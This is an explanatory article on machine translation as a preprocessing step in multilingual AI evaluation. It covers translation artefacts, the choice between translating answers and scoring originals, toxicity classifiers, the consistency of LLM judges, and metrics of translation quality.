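# Machine Translation as a Preprocessing Step in Multilingual Evaluation

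## Why evaluators translate, and what a comparison across languages assumes

Machine translation is translation by software, either a dedicated translation model or a general language model. People who evaluate AI systems use it as a preprocessing step, translating test questions before a model answers them or translating the answers before scoring them. Most tests, and many of the tools for scoring answers, exist only in English, while the models answer in dozens of languages. Translating takes far less work than building new tests and scoring tools for each language. But it also changes the text, and those changes can produce differences in results between languages that have nothing to do with the model.

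Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot is as careful in Swahili as in English. The team has 100 risky questions in English, such as "How can I open a locked car without the key?", and a classifier that labels each answer harmful or harmless but works only on English text. To test the chatbot in English, the team asks it the questions and runs the classifier on the answers. To test it in Swahili, the team translates the questions into Swahili, collects the Swahili answers, translates those into English, and runs the same classifier on the translations. The classifier labels 40 of the English answers harmful and 51 of the Swahili ones.

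The 40 and the 51 alone don't show why the results differ. The obvious explanation is that the chatbot is less careful in Swahili. But the translator may have made some of the questions vaguer, so that they no longer sounded risky, or dropped a warning from some of the answers. Or the classifier may label stiff, slightly odd English "harmful" more often.

Swahili is a realistic choice here. It is a national and official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives its use in health, education and banking as a reason to test AI systems in it. It is also usually considered a low-resource language, which means that it has little digital text, and especially little translated text, for training models. A language can be low-resource even if it has many speakers. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language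 Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, class Swahili as lower-resource because mC4, a large collection of web pages, contains little of it.

### Three uses of translation

Evaluators put translation at different points in the process:

- Questions out of English: English question → translation into Swahili → model answers in Swahili → scorer that reads Swahili.
- Answers into a common language: question written in Swahili → model answers in Swahili → translation into English → English scorer.
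- Both in one pipeline: English question → translation into Swahili → model answers in Swahili → translation into English → English scorer.

Most multilingual tests are translated from English. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for text generation in many languages. Most were translations of English originals, and the survey lists only four whose makers gathered the material directly in the languages tested. In a large recent case, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a group of government AI safety institutes translated 699 English prompts on crime, privacy and similar harms into nine languages, including Swahili. They used a mix of human and machine translation, which native speakers then checked.

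Evaluators translate partly because of cost and partly because asking the same question in every language looks like a fair test. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the second motive. A model that can solve a problem in one language should be able to solve it in another, so evaluators give it the same problem in both and attribute any drop in performance to the model. This works only if the problem stays the same in translation. The study found translation errors in a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, and these errors had a large influence on the apparent gaps between languages.

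Evaluators translate answers to suit the scorer. A *common language* is the single language, usually English, into which an evaluator puts all the data before scoring. *Translate-then-score* means translating a text into the common language and scoring the translation instead of the original. The scorer may be a classifier, as in the chatbot example, or an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or labels the output of other models. *BabelJudge* (2026) notes that LLM judges have spread quickly because they can approximate human assessment at a fraction of the cost, but warns that their reliability falls sharply in lower-resource languages. This drop in reliability is a reason to translate answers into English before an LLM judge scores them.

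The combined pipeline uses machine translation twice, once for the question and once for the model's answer. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* to compare the values that models express in 25 languages. An error in translating the question changes what the model responds to, so the only repair is to correct the question and run the model again. If the error is in translating the answer, it affects only what the scorer reads, and an evaluator who has kept the original answers can translate them again.

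### What translation does to a text

A *translation error* is a place where the translation differs in meaning from the source or is ungrammatical. Examples are a dropped "not" and a Swahili verb with the wrong ending.

*Translationese* refers to the regular features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the language, even when the translation contains no errors. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute it to the source text, whose grammar, structure and word choice carry over into the translation, whether a person or a machine made it. Someone translating from English into Swahili may keep the English clause order and choose the Swahili word closest to each English one. The result is correct, but a Swahili speaker writing without a source text would have put it differently.

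Both of these are properties of a text, whereas a *translation artefact* is any change in a measured result that comes from translating and not from what the evaluator is measuring. An error doesn't always produce an artefact. For example, if the translator misspells the name of the girl who buys the apples, the sum is still the same. An error-free translation can produce one if its style affects the model's answer or the judge's score.

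### The accounting of an observed gap

Take the score a model would get in a language if the translations were faultless and read as though a native speaker had written them, and if the scorer made no mistakes. Call that the true score. The *translation effect* is the change in the score when the actual translations replace the ideal ones. The *scoring effect* is the further change when the actual scorer replaces the ideal one. For any two languages, it follows that

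observed gap = true gap + difference in translation effects + difference in scoring effects.

An evaluator sees only the left-hand side. On the right-hand side, the *differences* between the effects matter. To illustrate, suppose that the true share of harmful answers is 45% in Swahili and 40% in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, and that the scorer is perfect.

| | Swahili | Igbo | Gap (Swahili minus Igbo) |
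|---|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful answers | 45 | 40 | +5 |
| Translation adds 6 points in both | 51 | 46 | +5 |
| Translation adds 6 points in Swahili, 14 in Igbo | 51 | 54 | −3 |

In the middle row both scores are wrong and the gap is right. In the bottom row the two languages have changed places.

English text usually isn't translated, so it has no translation effect to offset the Swahili one, and the whole Swahili effect remains in the measured gap. If the chatbot's true rate in English is 40%, then 5 points of the 11-point gap in the opening example are a real difference and 6 come from translation. This matters because evaluators report comparisons with English most often.

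Real shifts can be this uneven. Nawal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label answers in their original languages, then label them again under the same instructions after NLLB-200, Meta's 2022 family of open translation models, had translated them into English. The share labelled harmful rose from 51.4% to 58.8% in Swahili, from 46.6% to 57.1% in Igbo, and from 48.7% to 51.3% in Haitian Creole. Haitian Creole therefore went from about two points above Igbo to nearly six points below it. The samples were small. The team also balanced them by original label, so the percentages do not show how common harmful answers are. In Haitian Creole, only four of 76 labels changed. The Igbo shift is better supported, with 31 answers moving to "harmful" and 14 moving the other way.

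GPT-4o judged the Swahili answers first in Swahili and then in English translation, so the 7.4-point rise combines the effect of translation on the answers with any difference in how strictly GPT-4o judges the two languages. The Swahili answers had no human labels, so the higher figure could be the more accurate one. The shift also depended on where the answers came from. In a second batch, where the requests were in English and the model was told to reply in Swahili, the share judged harmful hardly changed (49.7% before translation, 49.1% after). An evaluator therefore cannot measure the effect of translating from Swahili once and apply the same correction to every set of answers.

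Translation can raise and lower a test score at the same time. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) expresses the score on a translated test, minus the score on a hypothetical naturally written version, as *TT + E*. *TT* is the effect of traces of English that help a model guess the answer, which usually raises the score, and *E* is the effect of distorted meaning, which usually lowers it. A total near zero may therefore mean that translation had little effect or that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Because the naturally written version does not exist, only indirect estimates are possible. The paper's estimates for Chinese were between 1 and 5 percentage points, and most were too uncertain to rule out zero.

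Language can affect a judge's scores even without translation. A multilingual judge should be what *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) calls "language-invariant", meaning that its scores depend on the quality of the answer, not its language. However, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges scored identical content differently across languages. On a scale of 1 to 5, the averages differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom.

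Purely mathematical measures can also be unfair across languages. A common one, bits per byte, is how unexpected a text is to a model, divided by the number of bytes used to store the text. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, so if the same content is equally unexpected in both scripts, the model gets a better score in Khmer. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this on ten languages, with models trained on parallel texts, and found a rank correlation of −0.94 between bits per byte and the byte length of the text. The pattern disappeared when the unexpectedness of whole sentences with the same meaning was added up without dividing by anything. The paper gives two criteria for a fair measure that apply well beyond this case. Script and text encoding should not drive the result, and the result should hold if one good translation replaces another.

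Translate-then-score is meant to shrink the last term of the equation by giving the scorer only one language to read, but it makes the middle term larger.

A gap between languages can still be real. *XLGoBench* (2026) gave models algorithmic puzzles in several languages and found gaps that its translation checks could not explain. In one check, the evaluators translated the instructions from the worst-performing languages back into English and compared the models' results with those on the original English. The pattern of scores also suggests that translation was not the cause. Every language reached nearly 100% on the easiest puzzles, and the gaps opened only at middling difficulty. Garbled instructions should have lowered scores on the easy puzzles too.

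*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) ran an AI agent built on Claude 4.7 through the same tasks in English and ten other languages, then sorted the failures outside English by cause. Model failure accounted for 55.4% of the gap between English and the other languages, translation defects for 34.5%, and mistakes by the automatic checker for 10.1%. Translation was the cause in 59% of the cases where the agent never succeeded in the other language, while the model was the cause in 75% of the cases where it succeeded on only some attempts. An evaluator who inspected only the cases where the agent never succeeded, which are the natural ones to check first, would therefore greatly overestimate the share of failures caused by translation.

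### Three conclusions that tolerate different errors

How much of this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim at the end.

An evaluation may report an absolute score, such as that a model answers 80% of Swahili questions correctly. Any shift caused by translation then changes the result directly, because there is no second score to cancel it. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared the scores of 11 models on the same questions translated by professionals and by Google Translate. Every model did worse on the machine translations, with a relative drop of 2% to 34%. Averages over many languages are absolute scores too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, from French to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. A model that scored 95% in 41 of them and 53% in the last would have the same average.

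Translation is less likely to distort a ranking of models within one language. If it lowers every model's score by five points, the ranking doesn't change. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that switching from human to machine translation barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.97). But this depends on translation affecting all the models alike, and sometimes it doesn't. Kreutzer and colleagues translated 250 prompts into another language and back (*round-trip translation*), then had GPT-4o compare the answers of two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma2 9B. Aya led by 0.18 in win rate with the original prompts and by 0.32 on average with the round-trip versions. They suspect that Aya handled translated text better because it had seen more of it in training. Aya won in both cases, but a shift of 0.14 would be enough to reverse the ranking of two models separated by 0.10.

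A ranking can also be stable but measure the wrong thing. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on translated versions of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on *native benchmarks*, tests originally written in the language being tested. Agreement between the rankings reached 0.89 on Kendall's tau when the native benchmarks covered ordinary school and university material, which means that roughly 94 of every 100 pairs of models came out in the same order. Agreement fell to 0.51, or about 75 pairs in 100, when the native benchmark tested facts about Sweden. Better translation might not have helped, since MMLU comes from the United States and contains little about Sweden. The Swedish test was also the only one that required free-form answers, which may explain part of the drop.

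A claim about the gap between languages is the hardest to support, because it assumes that translation affects every language equally, and its effects differ between languages with plenty of training text and those with little. In MultiLoKo, switching from human to machine translation barely changed the ranking but moved the estimated difficulty of individual languages by up to 12 points. Vij and colleagues report that model safeguards in their nine translated languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. A 12-point shift could erase or double a gap of that size. Vij and colleagues' native-speaker checks probably kept the shift smaller in their study, but they still warn that "cross-language equivalence is difficult to achieve".

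## Deciding whether to translate into one language or score the original

The team with the Swahili chatbot answers can translate them into English and use a well-tested English classifier, or leave them in Swahili and use a scorer that reads Swahili. Translating introduces errors into the text, while scoring the original usually means accepting a weaker scorer, or one that nobody has checked in Swahili. Which problem is smaller depends on the language and on what the team is scoring. To find out, the team needs Swahili speakers to label some of the answers.

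### The case for each

English scorers have had more training data and more testing than scorers for other languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) says that translating into English can work well for finding toxic text (insults, threats and hate speech) because English detectors are mature. According to the survey, translation is likely to cause the most trouble with dialects, messages that mix languages, and languages such as Swahili that pack a lot of grammar into single words.

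A common language also puts every answer on one scale. Without one, the same answer can pass in one language and fail in another under a single pass mark. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, one reward model (a model trained to score how good an answer is) passed 23% of a set of English answers and 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian. In one item, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of two answers accepts the premise. That answer scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian version scored +3.57 and passed. The model still scored the better answer higher in both languages, so the usual test of a reward model, whether it picks the better of two answers, would have missed the problem.

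If the judge reads only English, its skill in other languages doesn't matter. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that scores round-trip translations, shows its judges only the English that comes back. Their agreement with human raters was no weaker for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. But M-GATE is scoring the English text itself, while the Swahili team wants to evaluate the Swahili answers. If the translator drops a warning from an answer, a judge that sees only the translation can't detect the omission, however good its English is.

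The main argument for scoring the original is that translation can remove toxicity. If the translator turns a Swahili slur into a neutral English word, even a perfect English classifier will label the message harmless. Translation can also make a text more toxic. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), Meta's paper on translation for 1,600 languages, measured these changes by comparing the scores that OmniTOX, a multilingual toxicity classifier, gave each source text and its translation. Across 207 languages, NLLB-200 and three other systems mostly preserved the toxicity level of the source. This is reassuring for ordinary text, but it is weaker evidence about slurs and threats because the test set was a general one for translation quality. Newer tools such as OmniTOX could also score the originals directly.

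The weakness of original-language scoring is that evaluators often don't know how well their scorer works. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Another eight papers reported no check of the judge, including three that used it on low-resource languages.

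### Toxic text in 17 languages

The most direct comparison of the two routes is *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities. They collected ten data sets of human-written text in 17 languages, from Russian to Amharic, with toxicity labels from human annotators. For the English route, they translated the text with NLLB-200 (the 3.3-billion-parameter version), GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, and a copy of Llama with extra training in translation, then ran English-capable toxicity classifiers on the translations. For the other route, they ran classifiers on the original text. They used eight open-source classifiers in total, all fairly small models built only to detect toxicity.

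They treated two kinds of original-language classifier separately. A *matched* classifier was trained on the same kind of data as the test (for example, French social media posts for both), and an *unmatched* one was trained on something else. Evaluators of low-resource languages rarely have a matched classifier.

The study measures each pipeline by its *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier gives each message a score, and the evaluator picks a threshold above which a message counts as toxic. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic messages (the true positive rate, TPR) but also flags more harmless ones (the false positive rate, FPR). AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds:

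AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR)

It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and a coin flip has 0.5. Here are the best results the researchers found for ten of the languages, with the amount of web text in each as a rough measure of its resources:

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Matched classifier | Unmatched classifier | Translate, then classify |
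|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German | 428 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Levantine Arabic | 58 | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.3 | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |

Translation beat the unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat the matched classifiers in only three of seven (Amharic, German and Turkish). It tied them to two decimal places in French and Italian, fell short by 0.01 in Spanish, and lost clearly only in Russian.

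Translation's 13 wins should be discounted somewhat. In Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, it won with an AUC below 0.5, so the classifier tended to rank harmless messages above toxic ones, and neither pipeline is usable in those languages. Translation still won in nine of the ten languages where both routes did better than chance, which is a strong result. The researchers also picked the best pipeline for each language after seeing the results, and they had far more combinations to choose from for the English route. For Kannada, only one of the eight classifiers could process the original text. When they held the classifier constant and chose only the translator, translation won in 12 of 16 languages.

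GPT-4o was the best translator in nine languages, and the two versions of Llama shared the other eight. NLLB-200 was not part of the best pipeline in any language.

### Less reliable where it is most needed

The researchers then held one English classifier and one multilingual classifier constant and examined where translation helped most. For all four translators they plotted, translation helped more in languages with more web text. It also helped more when translation quality, which they estimated without human reference translations, was higher. The advantage of translating was more sensitive to both factors with NLLB-200 than with the language models.

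So translation helps least in the languages that have the fewest scorers of their own, though the evidence for this is weak in one respect. Five of the seven languages with the least web text in the study (Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) come from a single data set, on which both translation and scoring the original text did worse than chance. That looks more like a problem with the data or its labels than with five separate languages. Amharic, with the least web text of all, had the highest AUC. The paper advises reading its results as general trends rather than as findings about any one language.

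Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, had models respond to scenarios in eight languages and translated the responses into English for an LLM judge. As a check, they had another model, Gemma 3 27B, judge both the originals and the translations. The scores were close for most of the languages, but the Zulu translations were scored as more supportive of limiting rights than the originals, and more of them received extreme scores. Gemma may be poor at judging Zulu text, so the comparison doesn't show which scores were right. Still, the choice between scoring originals and scoring translations affects a Zulu result more than a Spanish one.

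If the translation pipeline is less reliable in some languages than in others, it can report differences between languages that don't exist. Suppose exactly 10% of a chatbot's answers are toxic in both French and Hausa. In French, the pipeline catches 80% of toxic answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so it reports 8% + 4.5% = 12.5% of answers as toxic. In Hausa, where the translations are poorer, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 15%, so it reports 6% + 13.5% = 19.5%. Hausa appears seven points worse, although the true rates are the same.

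Now suppose that half the answers are toxic in both languages, as they might be in a test built from provocative prompts. The same pipeline flags 42.5% of French answers and 37.5% of Hausa answers, so Hausa appears safer. As toxic answers become more common, the dominant error shifts from false alarms to misses. A high AUC in both languages wouldn't rule out this problem, because AUC is computed within each language and doesn't show whether one threshold suits both.

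### When the translator refuses

A language model with safety training may refuse to translate a toxic message and return an apology or a short lecture instead, which the English classifier then labels harmless. Removing these items still biases the result, because they are disproportionately toxic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are toxic and the translator refuses 30 of those and 10 harmless ones. The measured toxic share is then at most 7.3% instead of 10%, even with a perfect classifier. English answers need no translation, so none are lost this way, and the other language looks safer than English even when the true rates are equal.

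Models refuse to process some kinds of toxic text more often than others. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful English messages in neutral terms. The models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and data set. Most had their highest refusal rate on the data set with the most names of ethnic, religious and other social groups. If models refuse similarly when translating, a translated evaluation will lose more of its hate speech against named groups than of its other toxic text.

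To reduce refusals, *Translate, then Detect* trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation examples, and its refusal rate fell in every language. Another model had flagged the refusals, so human annotators checked a sample. Every flagged case in German and Thai was a real refusal, but only 75% were in Malayalam and 40% in Levantine Arabic, so the automatic count was too high in some languages. The retrained model produced a translation for every message the annotators checked.

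The retrained translator refused less often, but it raised AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text. *Translate, then Detect* warns that the extra training can make detection worse in low-resource languages.

Another option is a translation system that does not refuse content. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports running into refusals while translating training data. The team used a safety classifier to find the unsafe items, about 5% of the total, and sent them to Google's conventional translation service, which did not refuse them. That is sensible for training data but risky for measurement. If toxic and harmless answers go through different translators, a difference in style between the translators could affect the scores. An evaluator would do better to put every answer through the same non-refusing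 system and report how many items came back untranslated.

### How consistently LLM judges score the same content

The classifiers in the Meta study are small, and many evaluators now use an LLM judge instead. The study included one, Llama 3.1 8B. In six of the seven lowest-resource languages, the judge was more accurate on English translations than on the originals, and a conventional English classifier working on translations also did better in six of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and much stronger judges are now available, so these results are weak evidence about whether translation is necessary with a current frontier model.

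Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested larger judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They took five data sets with the same content in several languages, 25 languages in all, and gave five judges the known correct answers to mark. To see whether a judge gave an item the same verdict in every language, they used *Fleiss' kappa*, treating each language as a separate rater:

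κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper reports an average of about 0.3, but its individual results average lower, at 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was the most consistent overall, with a best result of 0.54. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Agreement with the English verdicts was highest for European languages, and one judge's agreement fell to 0.002 on Telugu mathematics.

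These figures make the judges look worse than they are. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* points out that kappa falls towards zero when nearly all the scores are the same, as they should be when every answer is correct. In Fu and Liu's results, GPT-3.5 marked 97.67% of the question-answering items correct, with a kappa of 0.14. Chance agreement at that rate is about 95%, so a kappa of 0.14 means a raw agreement of about 96% between any two languages. Llama 3.3 had almost the same kappa on translation items (0.15) but marked only 54% correct, which means a raw agreement of about 58%. Kappa alone doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is fairly consistent here and Llama 3.3 is not.

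*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) generated customer-support dialogues with identical settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, then checked whether the scores ranked the models in the same order in each language. Rankings were stable for simple measures such as vocabulary diversity, but not for LLM judgments of coherence and instruction-following, where some reversed. The paper attributes this instability to the judge because the generation settings were the same. But identical settings don't guarantee dialogues of equal quality, and rankings could also change because a model is better at Finnish than at Estonian.

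A prompt that helps one judge can hurt another, so better prompting is not an easy fix. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* compared nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges in 27 languages, producing over a million scores. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the choice of prompt 1.2%, and the interaction between them a further 5.6%. Writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya Expanse's average fell by 2.16.

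One of the nine strategies tells the judge to translate the text into English mentally and then score what it has understood. Of the strategies used on both translation and summarisation, it gave the most even scores across languages, but that doesn't prove the scores are right. It also had the lowest average correlation with human ratings, at 0.32, compared with 0.48 for telling the judge to act as a professional evaluator. On the human ratings of translations involving African languages, the only non-English ratings in the study, the two strategies' correlations averaged 0.27 and 0.40 across the four judges.

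This is not a fair test of translate-then-score as a whole. The same model translated and judged the text, so a judge with poor Yoruba had to rely on its own poor Yoruba to translate. The task was also a bad fit because the judge had to rate fluency, among other things, and translating a clumsy Yoruba sentence into English can remove the clumsiness.

### A decision rule

If the score depends on the wording itself, as with fluency, politeness or the use of dialect, the evaluator should score the original. Translation changes exactly the thing being measured. For scores that depend on content, such as whether an answer is correct or contains a threat, the choice depends on the language and the scorers available for it:

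| Language | Scorer available in that language | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Matched classifier that native speakers have checked | Score the original |
| Well-resourced | Unmatched or unchecked classifier | Translate, then use an English classifier |
| Well-resourced | Strong LLM judge | Either; translate if one pass mark must serve all languages |
| Low-resource | Nothing that native speakers have checked | Test both routes on a labelled sample before choosing |

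Translating toxic text requires a system that doesn't refuse, and a count of any items it fails to translate. Translating statements about values requires more caution than the table suggests, because a small change in wording can change the position they express.

The last row is the most common case in low-resource work and the most expensive. Native speakers label a sample of the original answers, and the evaluator scores that sample both in translation and in the original language, then uses whichever method agrees better with the speakers' labels. Automatic estimates of translation quality can help to choose a translation system beforehand, but they don't replace the labels. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend checking translation quality separately for each task, since a system that translates news well may translate insults badly.

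A sample of 100 toxic and 100 harmless messages is enough to detect a large difference between the two routes. At that size, an AUC of 0.85 is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, so the evaluator could detect a difference like the one for Ukrainian (0.64 against 0.85) but not one like that for Levantine Arabic (0.92 against 0.89). When the two routes are that close, the choice between them matters little for a score within one language. For a comparison between languages, the evaluator should still report scores from both, because routes with the same AUC can flag very different shares of answers. If both routes have an AUC near 0.5, as they did for Telugu, neither is usable, and people who speak the language have to do the scoring.

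## Measuring how good a translation is

Evaluators measure translation quality either to choose a translation system or to find the individual items it mistranslated. Choosing a system requires only an average over many sentences, and automatic measures are fairly reliable for that. They are much less reliable for single sentences, especially in low-resource languages.

### Counting shared words and letters

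The older automatic measures compare a machine translation with a *reference*, which is a person's translation of the same sentence. BLEU counts how many of the words in the machine translation, and how many of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c < r and 1 otherwise. Evaluators usually multiply the final score by 100.

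BLEU gives no credit for the right word with the wrong ending, which is harsh on languages with long, heavily inflected words. chrF therefore compares sequences of one to six letters, and chrF++ adds single words and word pairs. Both use the average precision P (the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference) and the average recall R (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation):

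chrF++ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R), usually with β = 2

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight than precision.

None of these formulas involves meaning. Suppose a chatbot's Swahili answer includes a sentence for which the reference is "A daughter should not have to obey her father after she marries." One system drops the "not", and another gets the meaning right in different words:

| Translation | Meaning | BLEU | chrF++ |
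|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter should have to obey her father after she marries. | Reversed | 74 | 89 |
| Once married, a daughter need not obey her father. | Correct | 17 | 48 |

In the reversed sentence, all 11 words match, along with 9 of the 10 word pairs, 7 of the 9 three-word sequences and 5 of the 8 four-word sequences. The fourth root of the product of these shares is 0.81, and the brevity penalty of 0.91 reduces it to 0.74. (These calculations ignore capitals and punctuation. The correct sentence has no four-word match, so its BLEU score uses the standard smoothing, which avoids a zero.)

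A value-laden statement often depends on one short word like this, and an overlap score barely registers its loss.

### Learned metrics and quality estimation

Learned metrics are meant to compare meanings. COMET, one of the best known, uses a multilingual language model to convert the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content. A small network trained on human ratings then predicts how a person would rate the translation. Google's MetricX is also trained on human ratings.

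*Quality estimation* does the same without a reference, by comparing the translation directly with the source. Evaluators need this for a chatbot's answers, because nobody has translated them by hand. COMETKiwi and Meta's BLASER 3 are built for this, and an evaluator can also prompt a general language model to rate the translation.

A learned metric is more likely to catch a missing "not". *Omnilingual MT* compared metrics with human ratings on translations between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian. The metrics mostly caught translations with the opposite meaning, but they penalised a single wrong key word too lightly. In one example, the Swedish word for "cucumber" was translated as "tomato", and the metrics lowered the score less than the human scale required. They also missed errors of formality and errors that only show up in the context of the surrounding paragraph.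 All four languages are European, so these results are little evidence that the metrics would work well for a language like Swahili.

Scores from learned metrics are also hard to compare across languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) used GPT-4o to insert serious errors into human translations from English into nine languages, and native speakers checked the results. Each test translation had a known number of errors, from zero to five. The metrics gave different scores to equally flawed translations in different languages, and the scores fell at different rates as errors were added. A lower COMET score in Sinhala than in French therefore doesn't show that the Sinhala translation is worse, and an evaluator who filters translations by score needs a separate cut-off for each language.

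In the same study, averaging over many translations made metrics much more reliable. Across the nine languages, seven learned metrics correlated at 0.83 to 0.90 with the known quality of whole simulated systems, but at only 0.32 to 0.48 with that of single translations. The gap may be wider for difficult text. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested metrics on passages from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and found that all of them correlated extremely weakly with human ratings of individual passages.

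Even average scores can mislead if a translation system has used the metric. Some systems produce several candidate translations and keep the one that a quality-estimation model scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour such systems. An evaluator should compare systems by human ratings or by a metric that none of them used.

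### Human scales

Bilingual raters using XSTS score how closely the meaning of a translation matches the source, from 1 to 5. Under Meta's guidelines, a translation that loses or mistranslates crucial information gets a 2, so one that drops the "not" from a sentence should score at most 2.

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each wrong stretch of text, or *span*, and label it with a type, such as omission or mistranslation, and a severity. In a common version, a minor error adds 1 penalty point and a major error adds 5, up to 25 points per sentence. The missing "not" would add 5 points, the same as a major error that leaves the speaker's position intact. For value-laden statements, the marked spans are therefore more useful than the total. MQM takes more time and expertise than XSTS.

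Raters don't always agree on either scale. *Omnilingual MT* reports an average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) of 0.57 for XSTS and 0.44 for a simplified MQM. Agreement was only 0.36 and 0.22 for French into Swahili. Meta's extended XSTS, which adds rules about formality and paragraph context, reached 0.80 on average and 0.84 for French into Swahili. Part of that improvement may come from Meta sending batches back for rework when raters disagreed too often.

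### Why the metrics are weakest in low-resource languages

A learned metric needs a language model trained on plenty of text in the language, and human ratings of translations to train on. Low-resource languages are short of both. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports an extreme case from Fongbe, a language of Benin. Human raters gave the best of three systems more than twice the score of the worst, while BERTScore, which compares a model's internal representations of the words, scored all three between 0.83 and 0.88.

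The lack of ratings matters less if the underlying model can draw on related languages. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), COMET and MetricX, which had no Esperanto ratings in their training data, agreed with human judgments better than BLEU or chrF++ did. Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from European languages, which these models handle well.

For African languages, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, collected more than 63,000 human ratings of translations into 13 languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Twi but not Swahili. They used them to train a new version of COMET on top of a language model that covers 76 languages widely spoken in Africa. These are the average correlations with human ratings in the ten languages they tested:

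| Metric | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.34 | – |
| BLEU | 0.37 | – |
| chrF++ | 0.49 | – |
| MetricX-24 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given five rated examples | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Standard COMET did worse than chrF++, which mostly counts matching sequences of letters. But the comparison favors chrF++, because the team had removed translations that people rated very highly and chrF scored very poorly, or the reverse, treating these as probable rating mistakes. Some of those human ratings may have been right, as with the correct paraphrase about the daughter.

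SSA-COMET's correlation fell to 0.33 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that its underlying model was not trained on, while Gemini's was 0.49. A team working in one of the 76 languages can reasonably start with SSA-COMET, as *AfriScience-MT* (2026) did for scientific texts. In other languages, a strong general model with a few rated examples is the better choice. Without the examples, the models did significantly worse. An evaluator should also fix the prompt in advance. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, agreement between four LLM judges on which prompts produced higher translation scores was moderate in high-resource languages (a correlation of 0.46) and almost absent in low-resource ones (0.04).

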